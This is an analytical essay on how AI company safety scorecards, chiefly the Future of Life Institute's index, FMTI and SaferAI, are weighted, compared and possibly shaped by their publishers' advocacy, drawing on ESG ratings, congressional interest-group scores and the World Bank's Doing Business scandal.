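Random weights aren't neutral either, because over many unrestricted draws every criterion gets the same average weight, which favours equal weighting. The results also depend on how the criteria are grouped. If a publisher split one domain into two, random draws would give that subject about twice as much weight. Random weights are therefore useful for testing how sensitive a ranking is to its weights, but they are a poor reason to adopt a new ranking. Readers who already have firm views about what matters would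 learn more by entering their own weights, where the scorecard allows it.

### Reweighting FLI's domains

FLI publishes enough for readers to test its ranking roughly. The table below converts the July 2026 letters for four companies into grade points:

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Current Harms | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
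| Safety Frameworks | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Existential Safety | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance & Accountability | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Information Sharing | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Average of the letters | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 0.68 |
| FLI's published score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 1.32 | 0.87 |

The published scores are all higher than the averages of the letter grades, apparently because FLI rounds the grades down. Any result from this table is therefore approximate.

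Anthropic scores at least as high as OpenAI and every other company in the index in every row, so no set of weights could put any of them ahead of it on these letter grades. Adeleke and colleagues call this absolute dominance. A change in the grades could still reverse the ranking.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, a small exception that the letter grades don't show because both companies have a C+ there. The lead must be smaller than 0.4, the gap between a C+ and a B-. Even with a lead of 0.4, OpenAI would rank first only if Risk Assessment had at least 57% of the total weight, assuming the other five domains shared the rest equally. A smaller share would be enough if most of the remaining weight went to Existential Safety, where the two companies are also close, but that would mean nearly ignoring the other four domains.

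Meta's fourth place is much less secure. Alibaba Cloud leads it by 1.0 in Current Harms, while Meta leads by an average of 0.64 in the other five domains. If w is the weight of Current Harms and the other domains share the rest equally, Alibaba Cloud passes Meta when

1.0 × w > 0.64 × (1 − w)

which gives w > 0.64/1.64, or about 39%. Combining the letters with the published overall scores shows how much the rounding matters: the true threshold lies somewhere between 38% and 49%.

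A weight of 39% is more than twice FLI's 16.7%, but someone who cares mainly about harm to people who use chatbots today might well give Current Harms 40% or 50%. That person could reasonably rank Alibaba Cloud above Meta from the same grades. No choice of weights would put Alibaba Cloud above Google DeepMind, which has a better grade in every domain.

For this pair, random weights have an exact answer that needs no simulation. If every set of weights that adds up to 100% is equally likely, and one company leads in a single domain by g and trails in the others by m₁, m₂ and so on, it wins in this share of draws:

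g/(g + m₁) × g/(g + m₂) × …

Alibaba Cloud leads Meta by 1.0 in Current Harms. It trails by 1.3 in Risk Assessment, 1.0 in Safety Frameworks, 0.6 in Governance & Accountability and 0.3 in Information Sharing. The two tie in Existential Safety. Alibaba Cloud would therefore outscore Meta in 1/2.3 × 1/2.0 × 1/1.6 × 1/1.3 of draws, or about 10%. Meta's lead is fairly robust if all weights are equally plausible, but a reader whose weights fall within that 10% would rank Alibaba Cloud higher.

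Lowering the weight of Current Harms would help xAI, which failed that domain. If the domain were dropped, xAI would score about the same as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which now rank fifth and sixth. Z.ai is officially ahead of Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01, but its letter grades are no better in any domain and are worse in Governance & Accountability. If Alibaba Cloud's lead in that domain is about 0.7, as the letter grades suggest, raising the domain's weight from 16.7% to 18% would put Alibaba Cloud ahead.

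## Comparing scorecards with one another

Reweighting a scorecard shows how easily its ranking changes, but it keeps the same grades. A reader who doubts the grades can compare them with another publisher's. If two publishers with different aims rank the companies in the same order, that order is less likely to reflect one publisher's agenda. If their rankings differ, they may have judged the same practice differently or looked at different practices.

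### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have long had this problem with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which grade companies on matters such as pollution, labour practices and corruption. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' 2014 ratings of the same 924 firms. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings, by contrast, correlate at about 0.99, because the agencies broadly agree that they are estimating the chance of default.

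Berg and colleagues split the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope: one agency includes lobbying and another leaves it out.
- Measurement: both agencies include labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other counts court cases.
- Weight: both agencies include labour practices and lobbying, but one gives labour practices more weight.

The agencies organise their indicators too differently for a direct comparison. Berg and colleagues therefore sorted all 709 indicators into 64 shared categories, adding a category whenever at least two agencies measured the same thing. They averaged each agency's indicators within each category, then used a regression to estimate how much weight the agency gave each category. The estimated weights explained 79% to 99% of the variation in ratings, depending on the agency.

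The difference between agency A's and agency B's rating of a firm then has three parts:

scope = Σ wᴬCᴬ over categories only A covers − Σ wᴮCᴮ over categories only B covers

measurement = Σ w*(Cᴬ − Cᴮ) over shared categories

weight = the rest of the difference

Here C is a category score, in standard deviations from the average firm, w is an agency's own weight, and w* is a single set of weights fitted to both agencies at once. Take two invented scorecards that rate the same AI company:

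| | Score from A | Weight in A | Score from B | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Whistleblowing | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Training data | – | – | −1.5 | 0.4 |

Scorecard A's overall rating is 0.4 and scorecard B's is −0.5, a difference of 0.9. Scope accounts for 0.6 of the difference, because only B lowers the company's rating for its training data. If the shared weights are 0.5 for testing and 0.3 for whistleblowing, measurement accounts for 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.5), or 0.25. The remaining 0.05 comes from differences in weight.

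For the real agencies, measurement contributed 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight only 6%. When Berg and colleagues used a different statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still mattered little. The agencies differed even on facts anyone can check. Their scores for whether a firm's chair and chief executive are different people had a correlation of only 0.59.

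Some of the measurement disagreement reflected a "rater effect", in which an agency that gave a firm a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in others. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible cause is that analysts specialise in firms and let their general opinion of a firm affect every score. Another is that some agencies don't give a good score to any firm that leaves the relevant survey question unanswered.

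Berg and colleagues consider differences in scope and weight legitimate, since people care about different things, but they see differences in measurement as a problem. This distinction also helps readers spot an agenda. Readers can see that a publisher has left out a subject and allow for it. If two publishers give opposite scores for the same practice, at least one may be wrong, but readers can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

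### FLI and FMTI on the same seven companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the FMTI team each published an edition of their scorecard in December 2025, and seven companies appear in both. The table also gives each company's points on 21 FMTI indicators on subjects close to FLI's: risks, mitigations, monitoring after release, and rules for how a model should behave.

| Company | FLI score | FLI rank | FMTI score | FMTI rank | FMTI points on the 21 related indicators |
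|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 1 | 46 | 1 | 15 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2 | 35 | 3 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind (Google in FMTI) | 2.08 | 3 | 41 | 2 | 9 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 4 | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 5 | 31 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 6 | 32 | 4 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 7 | 26 | 6 | 2 |

Wan and colleagues state four of these FMTI totals directly. The totals for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba follow from averages and comparisons in their paper, and Meta's could be a point too low. One passage gives lower totals for Anthropic (43) and Meta (28), which are apparently left over from an earlier draft. Using them would not change the order.

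The squared differences in rank add up to 16, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 16)/(7 × 48), or 0.71. The ordinary correlation between the scores, which is closer to what Berg and colleagues calculated, is 0.75. FLI and FMTI agree slightly better than the two most similar ESG agencies, but seven companies is a very small sample. Two random orderings of seven companies would have a rank correlation of at least 0.71 about 4% of the time.

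The two lists agree almost entirely because both put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three places and the other four companies in the bottom four. Within the bottom four, the rank correlation is −0.4, so the two orders are closer to opposite than to identical. FLI's scores for those four span only 0.19 points, which is a weak basis for ranking them.

### Why xAI ranks so differently

xAI causes the largest gap, coming fourth in FLI's order and last in FMTI's. Without it, the rank correlation for the other six companies is 0.89.

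Much of the gap comes from what each index covers. DeepSeek beats xAI by 18 points in FMTI, and 11 of those points come from 34 indicators on training data, computing, basic facts about the model, and outsiders' access to it. DeepSeek earned 12 of the 34, partly because it releases its models' weights, and xAI earned one. FLI's index barely covers these subjects, but it has a whole domain for safety frameworks, in which xAI got a D+ while DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had published no framework, got an F. With equal domain weights, the difference between a D+ and an F is worth about 0.22 points overall, which is more than xAI's entire lead over either company.

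The last column of the table is a rough test of this explanation. Limiting FMTI to subjects close to FLI's raises the rank correlation from 0.71 to 0.88, and adding FMTI's five indicators on protections for products built on a model raises it further, to 0.93. Someone else might choose a different set of indicators, but these results suggest that the two scorecards differ mainly in what they include.

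xAI still trails Meta and DeepSeek on the 21 indicators, and differences in measurement may explain why. xAI didn't write a report for FMTI, so the team relied on what it could find in public about Grok 3, xAI's main model in May 2025. FLI had xAI's survey answers and accepted evidence until 8 November, by which time xAI had released Grok 4.

The gap also looks larger in ranks than in scores. If FLI had scored xAI just 0.2 points lower, xAI would have come last on both lists and the rank correlation would have been 0.93. In FLI's July 2026 edition, xAI fell behind Meta and Alibaba. The correlation between that order and FMTI's 2025 order is 0.75, almost the same as with the earlier edition, but DeepSeek now causes the largest gap instead of xAI.

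### SaferAI and the companies each scorecard leaves out

SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks cover five of the seven companies. Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) come first and second, as in FLI's index, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all score below G42's 24%. With only five companies, two lists can appear to agree strongly when they match only in first and second place. Their rank correlation is then at least 0.6, even if the other three companies are in opposite orders. FMTI ranks OpenAI third of the five, so the lowest possible correlation between its ranking and SaferAI's is only 0.3.

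IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places in FMTI with 95, 72 and 66 points, but FLI graded none of them. As a result, Anthropic ranks first of eight in FLI's December index but fourth of 13 in FMTI, even though it leads the companies that appear in both. The choice of companies also affects who looks above average. OpenAI's 35 is below FMTI's mean of 41 but would be above the mean of about 30 without the top three.

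Adding IBM alone could greatly change how well the two scorecards seem to agree. If FLI had graded IBM, the rank correlation for the eight companies would be 0.81 with IBM in first place and 0.14 with IBM in last. IBM's transparency score doesn't show how FLI would have graded it, since IBM might disclose a great deal and still have no plan for controlling a highly capable model.

Companies can also affect which companies are scored. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and ten do not appear in the results. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) did not reply, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and Cohere were among those that declined. FMTI did score some companies without their help, including xAI and Anthropic, so refusing did not guarantee being left out.

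SaferAI grades only companies that have published a safety framework. Cohere published one and came last with 8%, while DeepSeek, which had not published one, received no score. This can make Cohere look worse than DeepSeek, although publishing a weak framework is arguably better than publishing nothing. FLI avoids this problem by giving companies without a framework an F.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

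Scorecards that use the same evidence can agree because they share its mistakes. FLI takes its four Safety Frameworks indicators, and part of the evidence for them, from SaferAI. For its indicator on technical safety research, FLI has used AI Lab Watch's record of what each company published. If SaferAI misreads a framework or AI Lab Watch misses a paper, the error can affect FLI's grades too.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose each scorecard's result is the sum of a company's true quality, an error that both scorecards share, and an error of its own, all independent of one another. The correlation between the two scorecards is then

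(V_quality + V_shared) / (V_quality + V_shared + V_own)

where each V is a variance, a measure of how much that part differs between companies. If all three variances are equal, the correlation is 2/3. If the scorecards had errors of the same total size but shared none of them, it would be only 1/3. The scorecards are equally accurate in both cases, so sharing errors doubles their agreement without making either one better. Averaging more scorecards would reduce their separate errors but not the one they share.

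Two ESG ratings, KLD and MSCI, for example, belong to the same company and probably draw on very similar data. Differences in measurement accounted for only 17% of the disagreement between them, compared with an average of 56% across all pairs of ratings. The shared source removed most of the measurement disagreement but did not make the data more accurate.

Scorecards that share indicators can still produce different results. In December, FLI gave both Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for their safety frameworks, while SaferAI scored Google DeepMind at least ten percentage points below Anthropic. FLI's reviewers evidently used their own judgment about what mattered in the frameworks. The two scorecards also covered slightly different periods, so changes in the frameworks could explain some of the gap.

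FLI and FMTI are less closely linked. Two of FLI's four benchmark sources come from Stanford, where FMTI is also based. FLI also gives credit for signing the EU's code of practice, which one of FMTI's leaders helped write. But FMTI drew its indicators mainly from research on transparency, and its team scored them separately. Its agreement with FLI about the top three companies is therefore better evidence than FLI's agreement with SaferAI.

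Even independent teams can make the same mistake if they all rely on what companies publish. Anthropic came first in FLI's index, SaferAI's ratings, AI Lab Watch and the 2023 Leverhulme review. Among the seven companies that both FLI and FMTI cover, it also scored highest in FMTI, and it came second to OpenAI in the study of White House commitments. All six rely heavily on company documents, and several give no credit when they find no documentation. Anthropic's high rankings are good evidence that it documents its safety work more fully than most rivals, but weaker evidence that its models are safer.

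### What a full decomposition would need

Applying the ESG method to AI scorecards would require scores for individual indicators. FMTI and SaferAI publish theirs, but FLI publishes only a grade for each domain. A researcher could ask FLI's reviewers to score each indicator, or have new graders do so from FLI's evidence, though those scores would reflect the new graders' judgment more than FLI's.

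Next, the researcher would sort the indicators into shared categories, which takes judgment. For example, FMTI's question about disclosing a whistleblower policy could go in the same category as FLI's indicator on the quality of such policies, or in a separate one. If the researcher separates them, a difference in measurement gets counted as a difference in scope. Berg and colleagues repeated their analysis with an independent set of categories to check that their own choices had not produced the result, and a comparison of AI safety scorecards would need the same check.

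The small number of companies is harder to overcome. Berg and colleagues could estimate the agencies' weights because they had 924 firms. With seven companies, many sets of weights would fit FLI's scores equally well. FMTI and SaferAI state their weights, so the researcher could use those, but FLI's reviewers would have to record theirs. The researcher would also need evidence from the same period, and would have to repeat the calculation leaving out one company at a time, because xAI alone changes the result so much.

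Stelling and colleagues mention no such breakdown in their review of earlier assessments, which includes FLI's index and AI Lab Watch, but they were reviewing work on safety frameworks, not on disagreement between scorecards. The ESG percentages are a poor substitute because those six agencies were all trying to rate roughly the same thing, whereas FMTI measures transparency and SaferAI measures the content of one kind of document. Scope therefore probably accounts for more than 38% of the disagreement between AI scorecards.

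## Checking whether a scorecard favours its publisher's cause

To check whether a publisher's cause has affected its grades, someone has to look at how the publisher picked its indicators and what it did with the evidence. Political scientists have done this for interest groups' ratings of American legislators, and a law firm did it for the World Bank's ranking of countries by their business rules. Comparing scorecards can't settle the question, because a shared cause can lead publishers to similar grades, and scorecards can disagree even when neither publisher has a cause to promote.

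### How interest groups rate legislators

Every year, the liberal Americans for Democratic Action (ADA) and the American Conservative Union (ACU) each choose about 20 to 25 votes in Congress and publish the percentage on which each member voted the way the group wanted. The votes are public, but a group can shape the scores by choosing which votes to count.

*The R2 = .93* (Brunell, Koetzle and colleagues, 1999) quotes Linda Fowler's 1982 conclusion that such scores "present a picture of Congress that is quite polarized". It also cites James Snyder's 1992 explanation that groups tend to leave out lopsided votes.

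To see why that matters, place four members on a line from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative). Each vote divides the line at some point, and everyone to the right of that point votes the conservative way. Suppose there are ten votes, with dividing points at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. A conservative group could count all ten, or only the two that split the chamber most evenly, at 45 and 55:

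| Member's position | Score on all ten votes | Score on the two closest votes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10% | 0% |
| 42 | 40% | 0% |
| 58 | 60% | 100% |
| 88 | 90% | 100% |

Nobody has changed a vote, but the gap between the two moderates has grown from 20 points to 100, and each moderate now looks the same as the more extreme member on that side. A group may have an innocent reason to prefer close votes, because a member's choice could affect the outcome. The exaggeration may also do limited damage. *Deference, Extremism, and Interest Group Ratings* (Krehbiel, 1994) found that, on average, it slightly biased the results of research that used the ratings to study congressional committees.

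Brunell and colleagues examined scores from the liberal ADA and the conservative ACU from 1971 to 1996. They expected each group to distinguish carefully among its friends and to score its opponents close together near zero. The ADA's scores for the House of Representatives fit this pattern well, with a standard deviation of 28 points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans. The ACU's results are less clear, because its scores for Democrats were slightly more spread out than its scores for Republicans. But the ACU gave House members a zero 1,031 times, and the ADA gave a perfect 100 in only 18.5% of those cases, so the ACU gave the same score to many members whom the ADA rated differently.

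Even so, the two groups' House scores had a correlation of −0.92. The groups wanted opposite things, and in 1995 they shared only one of the 20 Senate votes that the ADA used, yet each group's ranking was nearly the reverse of the other's. An agenda can therefore leave a ranking almost intact while changing how far apart people look and how many of them seem to fail.

*Pick Your Poison* (Kisaalita, 2020) describes how the American Conservative Union (ACU) scored senators on Neil Gorsuch's confirmation to the Supreme Court in April 2017. The Senate voted four times on the way to confirming him, and the Democrats Heidi Heitkamp, Joe Donnelly and Joe Manchin sided with the Republicans on three of those votes. The ACU counted only the remaining vote, on a change to the Senate's rules, in which every senator voted with their party. Heitkamp and Donnelly scored 0 out of 21 for the year and Manchin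 scored 8%, so the ACU put all three in its "Coalition of the Radical Left", for members who score 10% or less. The lowest Republican score was 48%.

If the ACU had counted all four votes, Heitkamp and Donnelly would have scored 3 out of 24, or 12.5%, and avoided the label, though the ACU could reply that this would count one dispute four times. If it had counted the confirmation instead of the rule change, they would have scored 1 out of 21, or about 5%, and kept the label. Choosing the rule change therefore doesn't explain their low scores, but it did remove the evidence that they sometimes crossed party lines. DW-NOMINATE, a standard measure based on legislators' wider voting records, put Manchin much closer to the most liberal Republican than to the most liberal Democrat.

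Kisaalita also studied the National Education Association, a teachers' union that rates legislators on education. Its ratings included votes that were not strictly about education, and they mostly reproduced the usual order from liberal to conservative. The order was much the same when Kisaalita used only votes on education. The extra votes therefore made the education label less accurate, but they were not the main reason the ratings looked partisan.

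### The World Bank's Doing Business index

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Its labour indicator gave better marks for lighter rules on hiring and firing, and its tax indicator for lower taxes on business. Critics objected to this for years. Trade unions argued that the labour indicator treated protections for workers as a cost and ignored their benefits, and the Bank eventually left it out of the overall ranking. The published method showed the Bank's preference, so a reader who disagreed could ignore those indicators.

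The later scandal involved changes that readers could not see. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, accused the Bank of treating Chile unfairly in the ranking. He resigned twelve days later. The Center for Global Development's *Data Manipulation Scandal Could Topple Heads World Bank and IMF Explained* says his concerns about Chile were well founded and also applied to India. In 2020 a whistleblower on the Doing Business team came forward, and in January 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate.

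The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), covers improper changes to China's data in the 2018 edition and to data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. China was set to rank 85th in the 2018 edition. According to Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, staff first tried to improve this rank through methods such as adding Hong Kong's data to China's. When that failed, they changed China's data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. At the time, the Bank was trying to raise capital from its member countries and hoped for China's support.

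The investigators also reported that the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressed for changes to the method that would help China. They said Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had become directly involved in the effort. She told Devex (*World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*) that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. The International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, looked into the matter and kept her in her post. The Bank ended the index in September 2021, when its board released the investigators' report.

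Romer had been responsible for the 2017 edition. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, he writes that the affair confirmed his concern about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings. A sensitivity analysis would not have caught the changes to China's data, because it starts from the published scores. An insider had to raise the alarm, and investigators needed access to the Bank's internal records to establish what had happened.

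### Between analysis and advocacy

Andrea Saltelli, a statistician at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, accepted that an index could serve a cause. His *Composite Indicators between Analysis and Advocacy* (2007) places indices between describing the world and persuading people to change it. *From Complexity to Multidimensionality* (Saltelli, Munda and Nardo, 2006) asked how well indices could support "data based narratives" in favour of reforming the European Union.

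In *Fallacies of rankings and ratings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) consider quality alongside advocacy and analysis, and warn that the three depend on one another. For example, an equally weighted average is easy to explain to a journalist, which helps a campaign, but may be hard to justify as a description of what matters. In a separate paper, they point out that the Human Development Index combines income, education and life expectancy, and that choosing those three subjects and weighting them equally are value judgments. Few people would call the index dishonest for that reason.

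If Saltelli is right, finding that a publisher has a cause is only the start. The older cases suggest some signs that the cause has affected the scores, although each sign can have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Older case | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An indicator rewards agreement with the publisher's own position | Doing Business gave better marks for lighter labour rules | The position really is good practice |
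| The publisher leaves out evidence that would help those it opposes | The ACU counted only one of the four Gorsuch votes | The omitted items repeat one another |
| Indicators stray from the scorecard's stated subject | The teachers' union counted votes on other matters | Those matters affect the subject indirectly |
| Those the publisher opposes all score near zero | The ADA and its Republicans | They really do badly |
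| Data or methods change shortly before publication in one participant's favour | China in Doing Business 2018 | Someone found a real mistake |

### FLI's campaigns and its indicators

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) both grades AI companies and campaigns for laws on AI. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), FLI's release for its December 2025 index, quotes FLI's president, Max Tegmark, complaining that AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants" and lobby against binding standards. The same page advertises a multimillion-dollar campaign, begun in February 2026, for state and federal AI safety rules. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Tegmark used the December results to argue for "an FDA for AI", an agency like the US medicines regulator. Companies would have to convince experts that a model was safe before selling it.

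The FLI indicator that most clearly tracks a company's positions gives credit for endorsing the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement. FLI lists the Statement among its own projects and, according to Kulp, enlisted public figures as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon to sign it. FLI is therefore grading companies on whether they support one of its campaigns. Its published definition of the indicator describes what the Statement calls for but doesn't mention FLI's part in it.

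That omission matters because readers may not work it out for themselves. Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2023), in *Heuristic Projection*, asked 3,178 Americans to place prominent interest groups on a scale from liberal to conservative. About 40% of the answers were "don't know", and people who answered tended to assume that a group shared their own views. In further experiments, people became more likely to support their representative after learning that a group had rated the representative highly, even if they disagreed with the group. These were surveys about American politics, so the effect may be weaker among people who choose to read about AI safety. But a reader who has never heard of the Future of Life Institute could easily take it for a neutral evaluator, especially since it calls its evaluation "impartial" in the index's summary. The same paragraph says that the index aims to create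 "reputational pressure" on companies.

Three other indicators in the Information Sharing domain also depend partly on a company's attitude to FLI or its cause. They cover whether the company answered FLI's survey, whether its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks from AI, and its involvement in shaping AI safety laws. Support for regulation evidently helps on the last one, although FLI words it neutrally, so a company that lobbied hard against a bill would also count as involved. FLI lists OpenAI's call for global institutions to slow development "when needed" among the company's progress highlights, and it recommends that OpenAI and Google DeepMind bring their policy positions into line with their safety commitments.

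FLI has a reasonable argument for looking at lobbying. A company that promises to be careful while working to weaken safety laws gives outsiders a reason to doubt the promise. The indicator on acknowledging catastrophic risk is harder to defend. FLI criticises Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of the most advanced AI. If they sincerely think those risks are small, they can earn credit for this indicator only by changing their minds or saying something they don't believe. FLI also reports that leaders' reassuring statements are an "unreliable proxy" for what their companies do, and alarming statements may be no more reliable.

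If a reviewer weighted the domain's ten indicators equally, full credit instead of none on one of them would add 4.0/60, or about 0.07 points, to the overall score. Full credit instead of none on all four would add about 0.27. That isn't enough to move a low-scoring company to the top, but Anthropic's 2.66 is only 0.04 short of a B-. A company with the same score and no credit for the Statement could gain a B- by endorsing it, without changing how it builds or tests its models.

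These indicators could also have decided fifth place. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 points and, unlike Alibaba Cloud, answered the survey. With equal weights, full credit for the survey alone would be worth nearly seven times that lead. Cumming reports that Z.ai's chief executive also signed the Superintelligence Statement, though a reviewer might not treat that as an endorsement by the company.

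Tegmark told Axios that the companies' growing participation in the survey "shows that they care". Meta, the only American company that did not answer the survey in December, answered the next one, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. Unless reviewers gave the survey indicator far more than an equal share of the weight, it could account for only about 0.07 of that 0.22 rise, and the rest needs another explanation.

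Z.ai's grades also count against the idea that FLI rewards its allies. The company's overall grade fell from a D to a D- after its chief executive signed the Statement, and it got an F in three domains, including Existential Safety. FLI gave low grades to nearly everyone, whereas congressional groups gave their friends high scores.

### What the reviewers believe

FLI leaves the grading to outside reviewers, which reduces the influence of its own views if the reviewers hold different ones. Axios notes that several of them, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share FLI's concerns. Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. FLI says it chose the panel for expertise and the absence of conflicts of interest. Reviewers with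 no financial stake in the result can still hold firm views about it, and FLI acknowledges that their backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

A reviewer's views affect the standard they apply as well as how they read the evidence. In Cumming's release, Russell asks companies for proof that they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, which he compares with the requirements for nuclear reactors. No company has come close to proving this, so a reviewer who applied the standard strictly would fail them all. Another reviewer who accepted the same facts in FLI's evidence but compared the companies with ordinary software firms might give Anthropic an A.

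A small difference in strictness would be enough to change the most quoted grade. Suppose all seven reviewers graded every domain, and the three whom Axios names were each 0.1 points stricter than less worried reviewers would have been. That would lower each company's score by 3/7 × 0.1, or about 0.04, which is the gap between Anthropic's score and a B-. The ranking would hardly change, because every company's score would fall by the same amount.

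Individual grades are confidential, so only FLI could check whether this happened, by comparing the grades from reviewers who have publicly supported strict regulation with those from the others. With only seven reviewers, the result would be rough. It would also be hard to separate the effect of reviewers' opinions from that of their expertise, because people who study extreme risks are often the ones who worry about them.

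### The index without Existential Safety

The most prominent choice that reflects FLI's cause is to give existential safety a domain of its own. Removing the domain shows how much depends on it. A company's average over the remaining five domains is

(6 × overall score − Existential Safety score) / 5

FLI doesn't publish exact domain scores. If it rounds them down to letters, as its overall grades suggest, Anthropic's D+ stands for a score from 1.3 up to 1.7. Its new average would then lie between (15.96 − 1.7)/5 and (15.96 − 1.3)/5, or 2.85 and 2.93. The same method gives these results for all nine companies:

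| Company | Published score | Without Existential Safety | Letter grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.85–2.93 | C+ becomes B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.40–2.48 | C becomes C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.15–2.21 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.44–1.58 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.92–1.06 | D- or D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.90–1.04 | D- or D |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.64–0.78 | F or D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.42–0.56 | F |
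| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.26–0.40 | F |

Only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud could change places, so FLI's interest in extinction doesn't explain why Anthropic comes first or Mistral last. A reader who thinks the whole domain is misguided can still use the ranking.

The headline result is more sensitive. FLI stresses that no company scored above a C+, and takes this as a sign that even the strongest are far from safe enough. eWeek put the same point in its headline. Anthropic would get a B- without the domain, or if FLI lowered the domain's weight from 16.7% to about 13%. As with the congressional ratings, the publisher's priorities changed how bad the results looked much more than they changed the ranking.

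A lower headline grade suits FLI's campaign for regulation better than a higher one, but that doesn't show that FLI chose the domain to lower the grade. The previous edition already had the domain, so FLI did not add it in 2026 to keep Anthropic below a B-. FLI's mistakes don't favour its cause either, because they make the companies look better than the table does. Besides the misprinted C+ for OpenAI, FLI writes that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety, although the best grade there is a D+.

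### The case for grading existential safety

FLI defends the domain by citing experts who consider such planning urgent, and concedes that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover it. But it may be understating the official support for part of the domain. The European Union's code of practice lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models have to assess, though it doesn't require companies to have a strategy against extinction.

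The best defence relies on the companies' own statements. Several of them are openly trying to build AI more capable than people. According to Cumming, their leaders have admitted that this could have catastrophic results, including human extinction. If a chemical company announced that its next product might destroy the town, the residents would expect to see a plan, whatever they thought of the odds. FLI is asking for such a plan, and its reviewers found that even the best three companies had "no explicit safety strategy".

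Three of the domain's four indicators would also interest someone who considers extinction unlikely. They cover whether a company monitors its own models for misbehaviour during internal use, publishes technical safety research, and supports outside researchers. A bank that uses AI agents to move money, for example, has good reason to care whether the developer can detect a model that ignores instructions.

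This defence works less well for the reviewers' marking. They called the leading companies' efforts "entirely inadequate", and one of them criticised the common research approach of studying a model's internal workings, saying that "detection is not prevention". Even if that is true, detection can still improve safety, as fire alarms make a building safer without preventing fires. A D+ combines the judgment that the leaders do more than their rivals with the judgment that this is far too little for the danger. The second depends heavily on how large the reviewer thinks the danger is.

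FLI could answer most of these objections without giving up its cause. It could state its role in the Superintelligence Statement wherever it describes the indicator, and publish the overall scores with and without the indicators that depend on a company's political positions. If the ranking stayed the same, its critics would have a much weaker case.

### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

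People who worry more about present harms have long accused FLI of focusing on the wrong risks. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote an influential paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and neglected harms that were already happening. They pointed to worker exploitation, data theft on a huge scale, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

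They were criticising the letter, which came before the index, but their list is a useful test of the index too. FLI's watermarking indicator partly covers synthetic media. None of the 37 indicators covers the people who label training data or whether companies had permission to use that data. A company could treat its data workers terribly without losing points under FLI's definitions, unless the matter became a reported safety incident. FLI mentions concentration of power only as one of the harms it finds hard to measure.

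The domains also favour severe or extreme risks. Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety mostly concern these risks and together make up half of the overall score, while Current Harms makes up a sixth. One of FLI's own reviewers made a similar criticism of Risk Assessment, calling the focus of companies' tests on a narrow set of dangerous capabilities "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

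If Current Harms counted for half of the total and the other five domains for a tenth each, the overall results would change little. Anthropic's score would be between 2.68 and 2.80, close to its present 2.66, and the top three would keep their order. The main change, as already noted, would be Alibaba Cloud passing Meta. But this only reweights FLI's existing grades. If FLI added indicators on data workers or copyright, the leading companies might do much worse.

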